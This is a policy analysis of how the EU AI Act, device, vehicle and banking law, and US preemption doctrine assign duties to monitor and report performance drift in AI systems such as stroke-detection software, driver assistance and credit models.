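*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a compromise for changes in driving conditions. In its example, a company has driven in a city in autumn and winter and wants to use that evidence for spring and summer. The method gives credit for the earlier miles, so the company needs fewer new ones. But it relies on the assessor's belief that the new conditions are at least as safe as the old ones, which is often what the monitoring is supposed to find out.

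Good overall figures can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. All the affected cars had already received an update to fix this. But NHTSA opened an inquiry in November into whether the update worked, and the NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin in January 2026. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Illegally passing a bus rarely causes a crash, so crash statistics would hardly change. Measuring this fault requires counting how often the cars meet a stopped school bus and how often they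 pass it.

### Language models that change behind the same name

A company that builds its product on another company's language model may not know when that model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that the provider can replace the model but keep its name, or change only the safety filters or default settings, and either can alter the model's answers.

Researchers have documented such changes several times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found large differences on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions twice, and its answers differed in 2.8% or 7.0% of cases. A test for drift has to allow for this ordinary variation. A more recent study by Kirgis and colleagues found that the balance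 of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations with ChatGPT-5 reversed within two months, although the model name stayed the same.

Choosing a fixed, dated version of a model may not prevent drift. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026, with eight runs each time. An effect that was strong in May was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper calls an unannounced update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the test software could also have produced the zeros.

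A single score may miss a change in one component of a model's behavior. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a fixed model version's bias in June and August 2026 and found that one component had halved while another stayed exactly the same.

A simple alternative is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and count how often their decisions differ, as *RADE* (2026) suggests. Suppose two versions of the stroke software each miss 50 of 500 blockages, with no overlap between the two sets of misses. Sensitivity is 90% both times, yet 100 scans now get a different result. Doctors who have learned where the old version tends to fail will need to know about the change. The company can only make this comparison if it still has access to the old version, which a language model's provider may have withdrawn.

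### From a statistic to a legal threshold

No drift statistic shows by itself that a legal threshold has been crossed. The AI Act's tests are whether a change affects compliance and whether accuracy is "appropriate", and the Act does not express either as a number. A hospital with few scans may be unable to prove a serious fall in sensitivity, such as from 90% to 80%, while one with enough scans can prove a fall from 90% to 89.5%, which may not matter.

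Solozobov notes that the AI Act does not specify how to monitor a high-risk system when outcomes are missing. Kolla and colleagues want regulators to set thresholds for acceptable drift. The Epic model's results differ so much between hospitals that a single threshold for every product would be a mistake, but regulators could require each manufacturer to set its own before the product goes on sale. The monitoring plan would then state the smallest decline that matters, how many confirmed cases are needed to detect it and how long collecting them should take. An assessor could then see that a small hospital would need four years to collect enough cases.

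The plan also needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose the limit for the stroke software is 85%, and it caught 84 of 100 blockages in the latest check. Its true sensitivity could be from about 76% to 90%. The maker has to act now if the rule requires action unless the data show that the software meets the limit, but it can wait for months if the rule requires action only once the data prove a breach. Article 20 of the AI Act requires corrective action when a provider has "reason to consider" that its system does not comply. That is surely a lower standard than statistical proof, but the Act does not specify how much lower.

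## Who must watch for drift

All of these tests require someone to collect the cases. The AI Act gives that job mainly to the provider, but the deployer usually has the cases in its files.

### How the AI Act divides the work

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The effort must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The maker of the stroke software must collect the data "actively and systematically" rather than wait for complaints.

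Article 26 gives the hospital a smaller job. It must monitor the software according to the instructions for use, inform the maker where relevant, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the software's purpose. If the hospital has reason to think the software may be dangerous even when doctors follow the instructions, it must stop using the software and tell the maker and the authority.

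Articles 72 and 26 do not fit together very well. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 does not mention diagnoses or say how often the hospital should report. A hospital that emails the maker when something looks wrong has arguably done enough. But the maker also needs the diagnoses of patients for whom nothing looked wrong, because some of those patients had a blockage that the software missed.

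The maker can ask for more in the instructions for use. It could tell hospitals to compare alarms with final diagnoses every quarter and report the totals, since vague instructions will lead to vague monitoring. But a maker may hesitate to ask for much if a competitor's product requires less work from hospitals.

Six months is also a short time to keep logs. The hospital in the earlier example needed 250 days to collect enough blockages, so it could legally delete its first logs before it had enough cases.

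### One monitoring plan for two laws

Article 72(4) lets banks and makers of Section A products add the AI Act's elements to a plan they already have, if that plan is equally protective. The maker of the stroke software can therefore have one plan, one team and one set of data.

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The legislators wanted to let providers fit the monitoring to their own organisation. That is reasonable, since a bank with hundreds of models and a start-up with one product need different plans. But authorities may find it harder to compare products if, for example, one maker reports the share of blockages its software catches and another reports how often doctors agree with its alarms.

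The amendment also left an inconsistency. Article 72(4) still describes providers as merging their plans "using the template". Read literally, it requires providers that merge their plans to use a template that is optional for providers with two separate plans. This is probably a drafting mistake, and the guidance could clarify it.

The guidance will arrive only three months before the high-risk rules start to apply to credit scoring. A bank should not wait for it, because the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation the bank needs for its conformity assessment.

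### Whether Article 72 applies already

The Omnibus postponed the classification rules but not Article 72, which formally took effect on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the monitoring duty as applying to Section A products from that day. If that is right, the maker of the stroke software already needs a monitoring system under the AI Act, two years before the other high-risk rules apply to it.

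This reading is hard to defend, because the stroke software cannot be high-risk until August 2028. MDCG reasons the same way about the grace period in the FAQ that OpenRegulatory reproduces. Article 72 also requires the provider to check compliance with Articles 8 to 15, and there is no compliance to check until those articles apply. No official statement seems to have settled the question, but a maker that follows device law in the meantime takes little risk.

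Many national authorities were not ready to enforce the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists only eight member states that had notified the Commission of their contact points by summer 2026, three of them provisionally.

The grace period for older systems will probably matter more. Article 111(2) exempts the "operators" of these systems, and that term includes deployers. If the exemption covers the stroke software, the maker has no duty under Article 72 and the hospital has none under Article 26. Device law would still require the maker to monitor the software, but the AI Act would not require the hospital to help. This is the wrong group to exempt, because the oldest products have had the most time to drift.

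### The provider has the duty and the deployer has the data

Suppose 60 small hospitals use the stroke software, each scans 20 patients a day, and 1% of the scans show a blockage. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% takes about 250 confirmed blockages, as calculated earlier.

| Who contributes data | Blockages per day | Time to collect 250 |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 0.2 | About three and a half years |
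| Six hospitals | 1.2 | About seven months |
| All 60 hospitals | 12 | About three weeks |

A single hospital cannot realistically detect this decline, however conscientious it is. The maker can, but only if enough hospitals send their results.

The hospital is better placed to notice false alarms and local changes. It sees about 250 clear scans in two weeks, enough to detect a rise in false alarms from 10% to 15%, and it knows when it has bought a new scanner or started to treat different patients. A sensible plan would have hospitals watch for these while the maker pools data on missed blockages from all of them. Even then, neither would notice a moderate fall in sensitivity at one small hospital.

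Privacy law limits what the hospital can share. Diagnoses are health data, which get extra protection under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR largely unchanged, so the maker can't treat Article 72 as permission to collect patient records.

But the maker needs only four totals from each hospital to detect a decline: blockages found, blockages missed, false alarms and clear scans without an alarm. The GDPR does not cover statistics that are truly anonymous. The maker needs the scans themselves only when the totals look bad, to find out why. Hospitals and makers should agree in advance on how the maker will get access to the scans, because negotiating this during a safety problem could take months.

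Checking for bias is harder. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets deployers as well as providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, within limits. But the hospital may not pass these data to anyone else, including the maker. It could send totals for each group, but a hospital with 73 blockages a year might have only four or five in a minority group, and totals that small may identify patients. The hospital must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so if the bias returns two years later, it will have only the totals it kept for comparison.

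Contracts have to cover the rest. The AI Act requires a written agreement between a provider and its component suppliers, but not between a provider and its customers. A hospital may reasonably want payment for its data, especially if the maker could also use the data to train its next product. The maker should settle the terms before the sale, because afterwards the hospital has little reason to agree to more work.

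Carmakers have less trouble getting data because their cars can send it to them directly. For vehicles, the authority, rather than the carmaker, depends on someone else's data. A bank that builds its own credit model already has the repayment records of the borrowers it approved.

### When a deployer or distributor becomes the provider

Article 25 transfers the provider's duties, including monitoring, to another company or organisation in three situations:

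- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A distributor that sells the stroke software under its own brand is an example, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, as a hospital might by retraining the stroke software on its own scans.
- It gives an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A hospital does this if it sets up a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

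Drift is harder to detect once a hospital retrains the stroke software, because results from the other 59 hospitals are then little evidence of how its version performs. The hospital has taken over the duty to monitor that version, but would need three and a half years to collect 250 blockages. If ten hospitals each retrain the software, each has this problem with its own version.

The original maker must help the new provider, including by telling it about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails. It is less clear whether this duty covers faults that the maker discovers years later through other customers. The maker can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignores such a statement from a chatbot company would have to monitor a system it knows very little about.

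### When the supplier changes the model

A provider may also depend on a company further up the supply chain. For example, a program might read emergency-room notes and flag patients who may be having a stroke, so that they get a scan sooner. It might rely on a general-purpose language model that another company runs on its own servers. If that company tightens the model's safety filter, the model might refuse to assess some patients, and the program might treat each refusal as "no stroke suspected". The program could then go from flagging 90 of every 100 strokes to flagging 80, even though its maker has changed nothing.

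This change is probably a substantial modification. Article 3(23) refers to a change to an AI system without specifying who makes it. The model is part of the system, nobody planned the change in the first assessment, and the program has become much less accurate.

It is harder to say who is responsible. The more sensible reading is that the supplier changed only its own model, and the maker remains responsible for the program it sells under its own name. Read literally, Article 25 would make the supplier the provider of a medical program it may never have heard of and release the maker from its duties, which the legislators can hardly have intended. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to publish guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, which would be a good place to confirm that the maker remains responsible.

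The maker would then need a new conformity assessment for a change it did not make and may not know about. If the program is a class III device, device law also requires approval before such a change, which is impossible if the maker learns of the change only afterward. The maker can reliably comply only if the supplier cannot change the model without its consent.

Article 25(4) helps the maker somewhat by requiring it and the supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other assistance the maker needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus changed the rule to mention AI models explicitly and allowed fines for breaking it. The article does not mention notice of changes, but the maker can hardly comply without it. A good agreement would fix the version of the model, require several months' notice of any change, and keep the old version available while the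 maker tests the new one. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, may publish voluntary contract terms. A large supplier may still refuse to negotiate with a small device company, which would then have to find another model.

The maker could instead download an open model and run it on its own servers, where the supplier cannot change it. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from the written agreement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The maker might therefore need an agreement with a company even if it only downloaded that company's model.

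A change by the supplier is one of the easiest kinds of drift to detect if the maker looks for it. Each night, the maker could run the program on the same 500 old cases with confirmed strokes. The program would normally flag about 450 of them, but after the change it would flag about 400, a drop far larger than the ordinary variation between runs. The maker would know by morning, without any data from hospitals. A hospital that relied on its own patients would need about 70 confirmed strokes to detect the same fall, which would take almost a year if it saw one every five days. The maker would still need the hospitals' data to detect a change in the patients, because the nightly test would not reveal it.

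### Why the AI Office does not supervise everything

Under Article 75, only the AI Office can enforce the AI Act for many AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying general-purpose model. Since the Omnibus, this includes systems built on a model from another company in the same group. The AI Office has this power because the Commission already supervises the models, so it can examine the model and the system together.

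There are exceptions for AI related to any product in Annex I, which includes medical devices and cars, and for systems that supervised financial institutions provide in direct connection with their financial services. The legislators wanted national authorities to remain responsible where a sector already has specialised supervision. If a language-model company sold its own stroke software, the medical device authority would normally enforce the AI Act for that software. That authority can compare a decline in the software's performance with the clinical evidence, which matters more in this case than knowing how the company trained the model.

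The disadvantage is that the device authority may not be able to get information about the model. Under Article 75(3), if the authority has tried everything appropriate and still cannot finish its investigation, it can ask the AI Office for help. The Office must then supply, within 30 days, the information it considers relevant. This should help explain a decline after the fact, but it is too slow to be the main way of detecting one.

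The exception for finance covers only systems that banks provide themselves. Suppose a technology company builds a credit-scoring system on its own language model and sells it to a bank. The AI Office would supervise the company's monitoring under Article 72, while the national financial supervisor would oversee the bank's use of the system. The financial supervisor might see defaults rise without knowing that the model had changed, and the AI Office might know about the change but not the defaults, so they would need to share what they know.

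### What hospitals do in practice

The best evidence on monitoring comes from American hospitals, which the AI Act does not cover. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, reports on a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, but only 58% did so for most or all. Another 18% did not know, which leaves about 3% that said they did neither.

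The 18% may be the most worrying figure, because the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, a maker that asks the hospital for results may not get an answer.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but a slightly wider group of hospitals, and found that 53% monitored most or all of their predictive models. About a third of the hospitals did not check most of their models for accuracy or for bias, and did not monitor most of them after introduction. Of that third, 28% already used a language model in their patient records.

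These figures probably overstate how many hospitals monitor their models. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and they described their own work. A hospital that looks at a dashboard once a year could count itself as monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, states that most hospitals with monitoring had no continuous drift detection, though ONC's published results do not show this. Many of the models in the survey predict outcomes such as readmissions or missed appointments, and hospitals may monitor imaging software more or less closely than those models.

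Hospitals are checking more of their models before relying on them. According to the University of Minnesota, 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated their accuracy in 2023, and 44% evaluated them for bias. ONC found that the share of hospitals that checked most or all of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57% between 2023 and 2024. The survey first included a question about monitoring in 2024, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

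ONC reports that 74% of hospitals held several groups accountable for evaluating predictive AI, such as a special committee, department heads and a senior executive. This brings in more expertise, but each group may assume that another is watching for a slow decline in performance.

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that well-resourced health systems evaluated their models more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas. If the well-resourced systems also send more data to makers, the pooled results will mostly reflect their patients. The stroke software could then get worse at rural hospitals without much effect on the maker's figures.

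### Shared registries and independent monitors

A shared registry could solve part of the data problem. Many countries already have registries that track hip and knee implants across hospitals. A registry for stroke software would collect the four totals from every hospital, along with the software version and scanner type. The 60 hospitals could then detect a general decline in about three weeks, and the registry could also compare competing products.

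The work may be too much for small hospitals. If a clerk needs two minutes to match each scan with the final diagnosis, a hospital with 7,300 scans a year needs 243 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work, to contribute 73 blockages. Software could automate much of this, but the hospitals with the fewest staff are the least likely to have it. A voluntary registry would therefore probably have the same bias towards wealthy hospitals as the makers' own data. Makers could also fairly object to a ranking that ignores differences between patients, since a product may look worse only because its customers treat harder cases.

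Under the AI Act, the provider chooses what to measure, analyses the results and decides whether its own product needs correcting. An independent monitor would avoid this conflict of interest because it would have no sales to protect. It would not always need the product's code if it used the method that Fang and colleagues tested.

An outside monitor has a reason to keep the maker happy if the maker chooses and pays it. The maker might also stop looking for problems because someone else is doing it. The authority could solve the first problem by hiring the monitor itself, using money from a small fee on each product. The law could solve the second by keeping the maker fully responsible whatever the monitor finds.

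Publishing the monitoring plans would be cheaper than either option. Under the Act, these plans are meant for authorities and notified bodies. If makers had to publish at least their measures, thresholds and expected number of cases, a hospital could check before buying the software whether the maker had a realistic chance of detecting a decline in performance.

### Where nobody has the duty or the data

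The table shows how the duties will work for systems outside the grace period once the high-risk rules apply. "Nobody" marks a cell, or part of a cell, that would otherwise be empty.

| System | Who must monitor it | Who has the outcomes | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke software that a hospital buys | The maker, with some help from the hospital | The hospital | The device authority |
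| Software that a hospital builds for its own patients | The hospital, under device law only | The hospital | The device authority, but nobody assesses it before use |
| Driver assistance | The carmaker, under vehicle law | The carmaker, as far as the cars record them | The authority that approved it, but nobody clearly for gradual declines in other countries |
| Automatic emergency braking | Nobody has to send yearly reports under UN Regulation No 152 | The carmaker, as far as the cars record them | The authority that approved it |
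| Credit model that a bank builds | The bank | The bank for approved loans, nobody for refused applicants | The financial supervisor |
| Credit model that a bank buys | The seller, alongside the bank's own monitoring | The bank for approved loans, nobody for refused applicants | The financial supervisor for the bank, and another authority or the AI Office for the seller |
| Language model inside a medical device | The device maker, but nobody at the model's supplier has to monitor the device | The hospital | The device authority for the device, and the AI Office for the model |

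## Reporting failures to more than one authority

A company that monitors its AI system still has to decide which problems to report, to whom and how quickly. Device, vehicle and banking law already had reporting rules when the AI Act added its own, and legislators tried to avoid making companies report the same event twice.

### The AI Act's serious incident report

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report any "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products already on sale) in the country where it happened. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, this means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

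- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it finds that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The provider can send an incomplete report first if it needs more time.

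The AI Act required the European Commission to publish guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), that September. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but none seems to have appeared, and Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* still lists the document as a draft. The Commission's draft predates the Omnibus and has gaps, such as a missing example in the paragraph on medical devices.

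The draft's definition of a malfunction is its most useful part for systems that change. It includes a failure to maintain the performance stated in the technical documentation, and one of its examples is "significant drops in accuracy". Drift can therefore be a malfunction, but the provider doesn't have to report it under Article 73 until it leads to one of the four results.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, its duties pass to the deployer. A clinic that calls a small software company on a Friday evening and gets no answer could therefore become responsible on Saturday evening for reporting and investigating the incident.

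Under Article 73(6), a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft counts software updates, changed settings and overwritten training data as possible alterations. A provider can still retrain a failing model at once if it notifies the authority first, and it should keep a copy of the old version. The rule is harder to apply to a system that learns in use, because the system may alter itself before anyone has noticed the incident.

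The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the manufacturer realised it was reportable. If a system drifts slowly, these dates could be months apart. The deadline in Article 73 runs from awareness of the incident, so a provider that counts from the last of these dates may report too late.

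### Four reporting systems

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | An incident or malfunction that leads to one of the four results | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority where it happened |
| Device law, MDR Article 87 | An incident that led or might lead to death, a serious deterioration in health or a serious public health threat | 15 days, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration, 2 for a public health threat | The device authority where it happened |
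| Vehicle law, such as UN Regulation 171 and Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | A safety-critical occurrence, such as a crash with injuries | Promptly, with separate regular reports on performance | The authority that approved the vehicle |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Article 19 | A major incident affecting a bank's information technology | 4 hours after the bank classifies it as major, normally within 24 hours of noticing it, then two further reports | The bank's financial supervisor |

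Device law can require reports of failures that the AI Act does not. If the stroke software misses a blocked artery but the radiologist spots it in time, nobody is harmed, so the AI Act requires no report. Under the MDR, the same miss may be reportable because it might have led to a death. The MDR also treats a "deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device" as an incident in itself.

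DORA has the shortest deadline but is the least suited to AI errors, because it covers only unplanned events that compromise the security of a bank's systems and harm its data or services. A hacker who tampers with the credit-scoring model may cause such an event, but a recession that makes the model's predictions wrong does not, even if the bank refuses thousands of loans as a result.

### When only breaches of fundamental rights remain

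Article 73(10) limits AI Act reports on medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. So the maker of the stroke software reports injuries and deaths only under device law, but reports discrimination under the AI Act. Each member state chooses which authority receives the AI Act reports, and it need not choose its device authority.

Article 73(9) does the same for systems in Annex III if their provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. The draft treats DORA as equivalent for financial entities that provide credit-scoring systems. Taylor Wessing (2025) welcomes these rules because they avoid redundant procedures and clarify which law applies.

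They prevent most double reporting, but calling DORA "equivalent" overstates the similarity, since it deals with a different kind of failure. For credit scoring, this probably matters little. Wrongly refusing someone credit rarely causes death or property damage, so discrimination is the main harm that Article 73 would have covered anyway. The Commission should be more careful with other systems, where a reporting duty for cyberattacks could replace one for physical harm.

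The draft's definition of the remaining breaches is a larger problem. The AI Act mentions no minimum size, but the draft would require reports only on breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". (The Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights.) The Commission reasonably wants to spare authorities a flood of reports that need no action. One of its examples of a reportable breach is a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. But the draft also gives one person's wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect harm, without explaining how that fits with the large-scale test.

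This test could delay reports of harm from drift for a long time. Suppose that over two years and several retrainings, the credit model gradually starts to refuse more women unfairly. The first few hundred unfair refusals may not count as large-scale, and by the time the total does, the bank may have refused thousands of people. If the bank lends in enough countries for this to be a widespread infringement, it then has only two days to report the problem.

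The exemption in Article 73(9) depends on who provides the system. A technology company that sells a credit model to banks is usually not a financial entity, so Article 73 applies to it in full unless it is subject to another equivalent duty. If the AI Office supervises the company, the company reports to the AI Office under Article 75(1a). The AI Office must then pass the information to the authority in the provider's country, but the paragraph does not mention the authority in the country where the applicants live.

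Other products, such as AI toys, get no relief from double reporting, so a toy maker may have to report the same accident under both the AI Act and toy-safety law. The European Commission has promised to explain later how the two laws interact. Driver assistance falls under Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's incident-reporting rule, Article 73, does not apply to it.

### Why a slow decline goes unreported

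All four systems require a report when an event occurs, but slow drift may only make familiar mistakes more common. Suppose software that ranks emergency calls gives low priority to 100 of every 1,000 life-threatening calls, and two years later it does so for 150. Of those 150 mistakes, 100 would have happened without the decline, and nobody can tell which ones.

Under the draft, a malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. If the malfunction is the decline in accuracy, none of the 150 cases meets this test, because the chance that the decline caused any one of them is one in three. Errors would have to more than double from their level before the decline for it to be the probable cause of any particular death.

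The draft also lists "misclassifications" as malfunctions, so each wrongly ranked call could count on its own. The provider would then report every death that such a mistake probably caused, including those that would have happened at the original error rate. The authority would receive more reports but would still have to compare them over time to notice the decline. If the software is used in ten countries, each country's authority gets a few of the reports. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission could add them up, but Article 73 does not require it to look for trends.

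The MDR requires a report if a causal link is "reasonably possible", and a one-in-three chance should meet that standard. But someone has to suspect the software first, and doctors know that it sometimes misses a blockage, so one more miss does not look like a fault to them.

American data suggest that incident reports reveal little about AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's public database of device problems. It found 943 reports for 823 AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Nearly all the reports concerned a few products, so most of the devices had none. Some of these devices probably work well, but hundreds of AI products are unlikely to have gone years without a harmful error. The paper also argues that the database is poorly suited to recording problems such as concept drift.

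Even the existing reports are often too vague to show whether AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 of them. About a quarter (108) possibly involved the AI, and another 148 contained too little information to tell. Counting the reports that describe degraded performance would be harder still, because each report usually covers one event and a decline shows up only across many.

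### Could trend reports fill the gap?

Device manufacturers usually report single events, but Article 88 of the MDR also requires them to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. This duty applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and creates a risk that could be unacceptable given the benefits. The manufacturer sets the expected frequency in its technical documentation, and the statistical method and observation period in its monitoring plan. Article 88 has no fixed deadline for these reports.

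This is close to what slow drift requires, but Article 88 has several weaknesses for AI.

Trend reporting covers only minor incidents. A missed stroke could kill someone, so every miss is arguably a serious incident that belongs in an individual report. The manufacturer would then use trend reports for false alarms and short delays, but not for missed strokes, which are the most important errors.

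The manufacturer also has to know about the incidents. Suppose radiologists at the software's 60 hospitals catch about 400 of its misses a year, the device authority accepts these as minor incidents, and hospitals report a tenth of them. The manufacturer hears of 40. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, radiologists catch 600 misses and the manufacturer hears of 60, a statistically significant increase. But if busy radiologists now report only 7% of the misses, the manufacturer hears of 42 and doesn't notice the decline in sensitivity.

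Finally, the manufacturer has a lot of discretion. It can set a generous expected frequency, or argue that software with 85% sensitivity still does more good than harm. The second argument may be true, but the authority cannot judge it if the manufacturer does not report.

A version for AI could fix most of this by using confirmed outcomes instead of complaints. The provider would report when a measure in its monitoring plan, such as the share of blockages missed, crossed a limit that an assessor had approved. The same rule could apply to a bank whose model increasingly rejects creditworthy women. Regular reports like those in vehicle law are another option, if the authority has the staff to read them.

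DORA's detailed rules offer a smaller precedent. If a bank has at least two incidents with the same apparent cause within six months, and together they are serious enough, it must treat them as one major incident. The AI Act could use a similar rule to add up small errors.

### The stroke software after a scanner upgrade

Suppose a group of six hospitals upgrades its scanners in January, after the AI Act's rules for devices have started to apply. The new images look slightly different, and the stroke software now catches 80% of blocked arteries instead of 90%. Over three months, the hospitals scan about 110 patients with a blockage. The software misses 22 of them instead of the usual 11. Radiologists find 18 of the 22 themselves, but four patients get treatment late, and one of them dies in March.

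Under the draft's interpretation, the hospital where the patient died has to tell the maker within 24 hours if it identifies the death as a serious incident involving the software. But the hospital may well attribute the death to human error instead, because a radiologist also missed the blockage.

If the maker does hear of the death, it has ten days to report it to the device authority. It should also report the other late treatments if they seriously harmed the patients. The 18 misses that radiologists caught might have led to serious harm too, but the hospitals may have no reason to mention them unless national law or their contract requires it.

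The maker could file a trend report if it treats those 18 misses as minor incidents. These six hospitals would usually have nine, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the maker's plan tracks only the total for all 60 hospitals, the maker will see about 98 such misses against an expected 89, which is well within ordinary variation. The plan would have to separate the results by scanner type for the maker to detect the increase.

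The AI Act requires no report from the maker unless the failure also breaches fundamental rights. Even if the new images caused the software to miss far more strokes in women than in men, about a dozen patients in one hospital group might not be "large scale" under the draft. If the EU moves medical devices to Section B, Article 73 will no longer apply to the software.

The authority may instead learn of the problem when the manufacturer reports a corrective action. Under Article 87 of the MDR, a manufacturer must also report a corrective action it takes to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident, normally before the action starts. If the manufacturer traces the misses to the new scanners and sends out a warning or an update, it has to tell the device authority, even if no patient has died. This is probably the best existing way for authorities to learn of drift, because nobody has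 to link the decline to a particular patient. But it works only if the manufacturer's own monitoring has found the decline.

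## How the United States, South Korea and the United Kingdom divide the task

The EU applies two laws to the stroke software and then tries to reduce the overlap. In the United States, federal law governs devices and cars, states pass the general AI laws, and a doctrine called preemption determines when federal law overrides state law. South Korea has a general AI law, but companies can meet some of its duties by complying with sector law. The United Kingdom has no general AI law, so each regulator works alone.

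### American device law and the states

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976, a federal law, bar states from imposing a requirement on a device that differs from, or adds to, a federal requirement for that device, if the state requirement relates to safety, effectiveness or another matter the federal one covers. Lawsuits also count as state requirements, because a jury verdict that a design is negligent in effect requires the manufacturer to change it.

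In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that failed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through the 510(k) route, in which it reviews whether a device is equivalent to an older one, not whether it is safe. The Court allowed the suit because the federal rules on manufacturing and labelling applied to almost every device and were not specific to this one. It also allowed state rules that merely duplicate the FDA's.

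The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008). A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The device had premarket approval, and the FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for such approval. The manufacturer must then make the device almost exactly as the FDA approved it. The Court treated that as a federal requirement specific to the catheter and barred the state-law claims. It left open "parallel" claims, in which the state duty matches the federal one. Courts still follow this approach. Reed Smith's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder* describes a recent case about a child's hearing implant in which most of the claims failed but three based on negligence survived.

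Roughly 96% of AI devices in the United States came through the 510(k) route, so *Lohr* is the more relevant case for most of them. The law is less clear for the De Novo route, which the first American stroke-alert program took in 2018. *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?* (Simon, Shachar and Cohen, 2024) points out that the Supreme Court has never applied the clause to De Novo devices. The FDA usually sets special controls for a new type of device, and later products of that type must follow them. A manufacturer could argue that these controls are the specific federal requirements that were missing in *Lohr*.

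### Would a state duty to monitor survive?

Suppose a state required the maker of any high-risk AI system to compare its results with confirmed outcomes every quarter.

For a device with premarket approval, federal law would probably preempt the state's duty because it adds to what the FDA requires. The state could enforce it only if the FDA had already imposed the same check. The state might reply that its law also covers hiring software and credit models, and that an FDA regulation exempts general requirements not limited to devices from preemption. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about general duties of care in *Riegel*.

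For a 510(k) device, the duty would have a good chance of surviving federal pre-emption, unless special controls already covered monitoring. A maker with an authorised change control plan could argue that the plan is a federal requirement specific to its device. That argument is fairly good against a state rule on how to test updates, but weaker against a duty to look for drift between updates. No court seems to have decided the point.

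A state would face less legal risk if it put the duty on hospitals. States have long regulated medical practice, and requiring a hospital to compare alarms with its own diagnoses does not regulate how the maker builds the product. Hospitals also have the data.

*Riegel* fits drifting software badly. The Court reasoned that the FDA had found the approved form of the device reasonably safe, so the manufacturer should not depart from it. But a locked program's performance can drift even while the program matches its specifications. Tschider argues that if the FDA can't reasonably reduce the risk of injury from AI devices, injured patients should be able to rely on product liability claims. That argument is strongest for harm from drift, which the FDA could not have seen when it approved the device.

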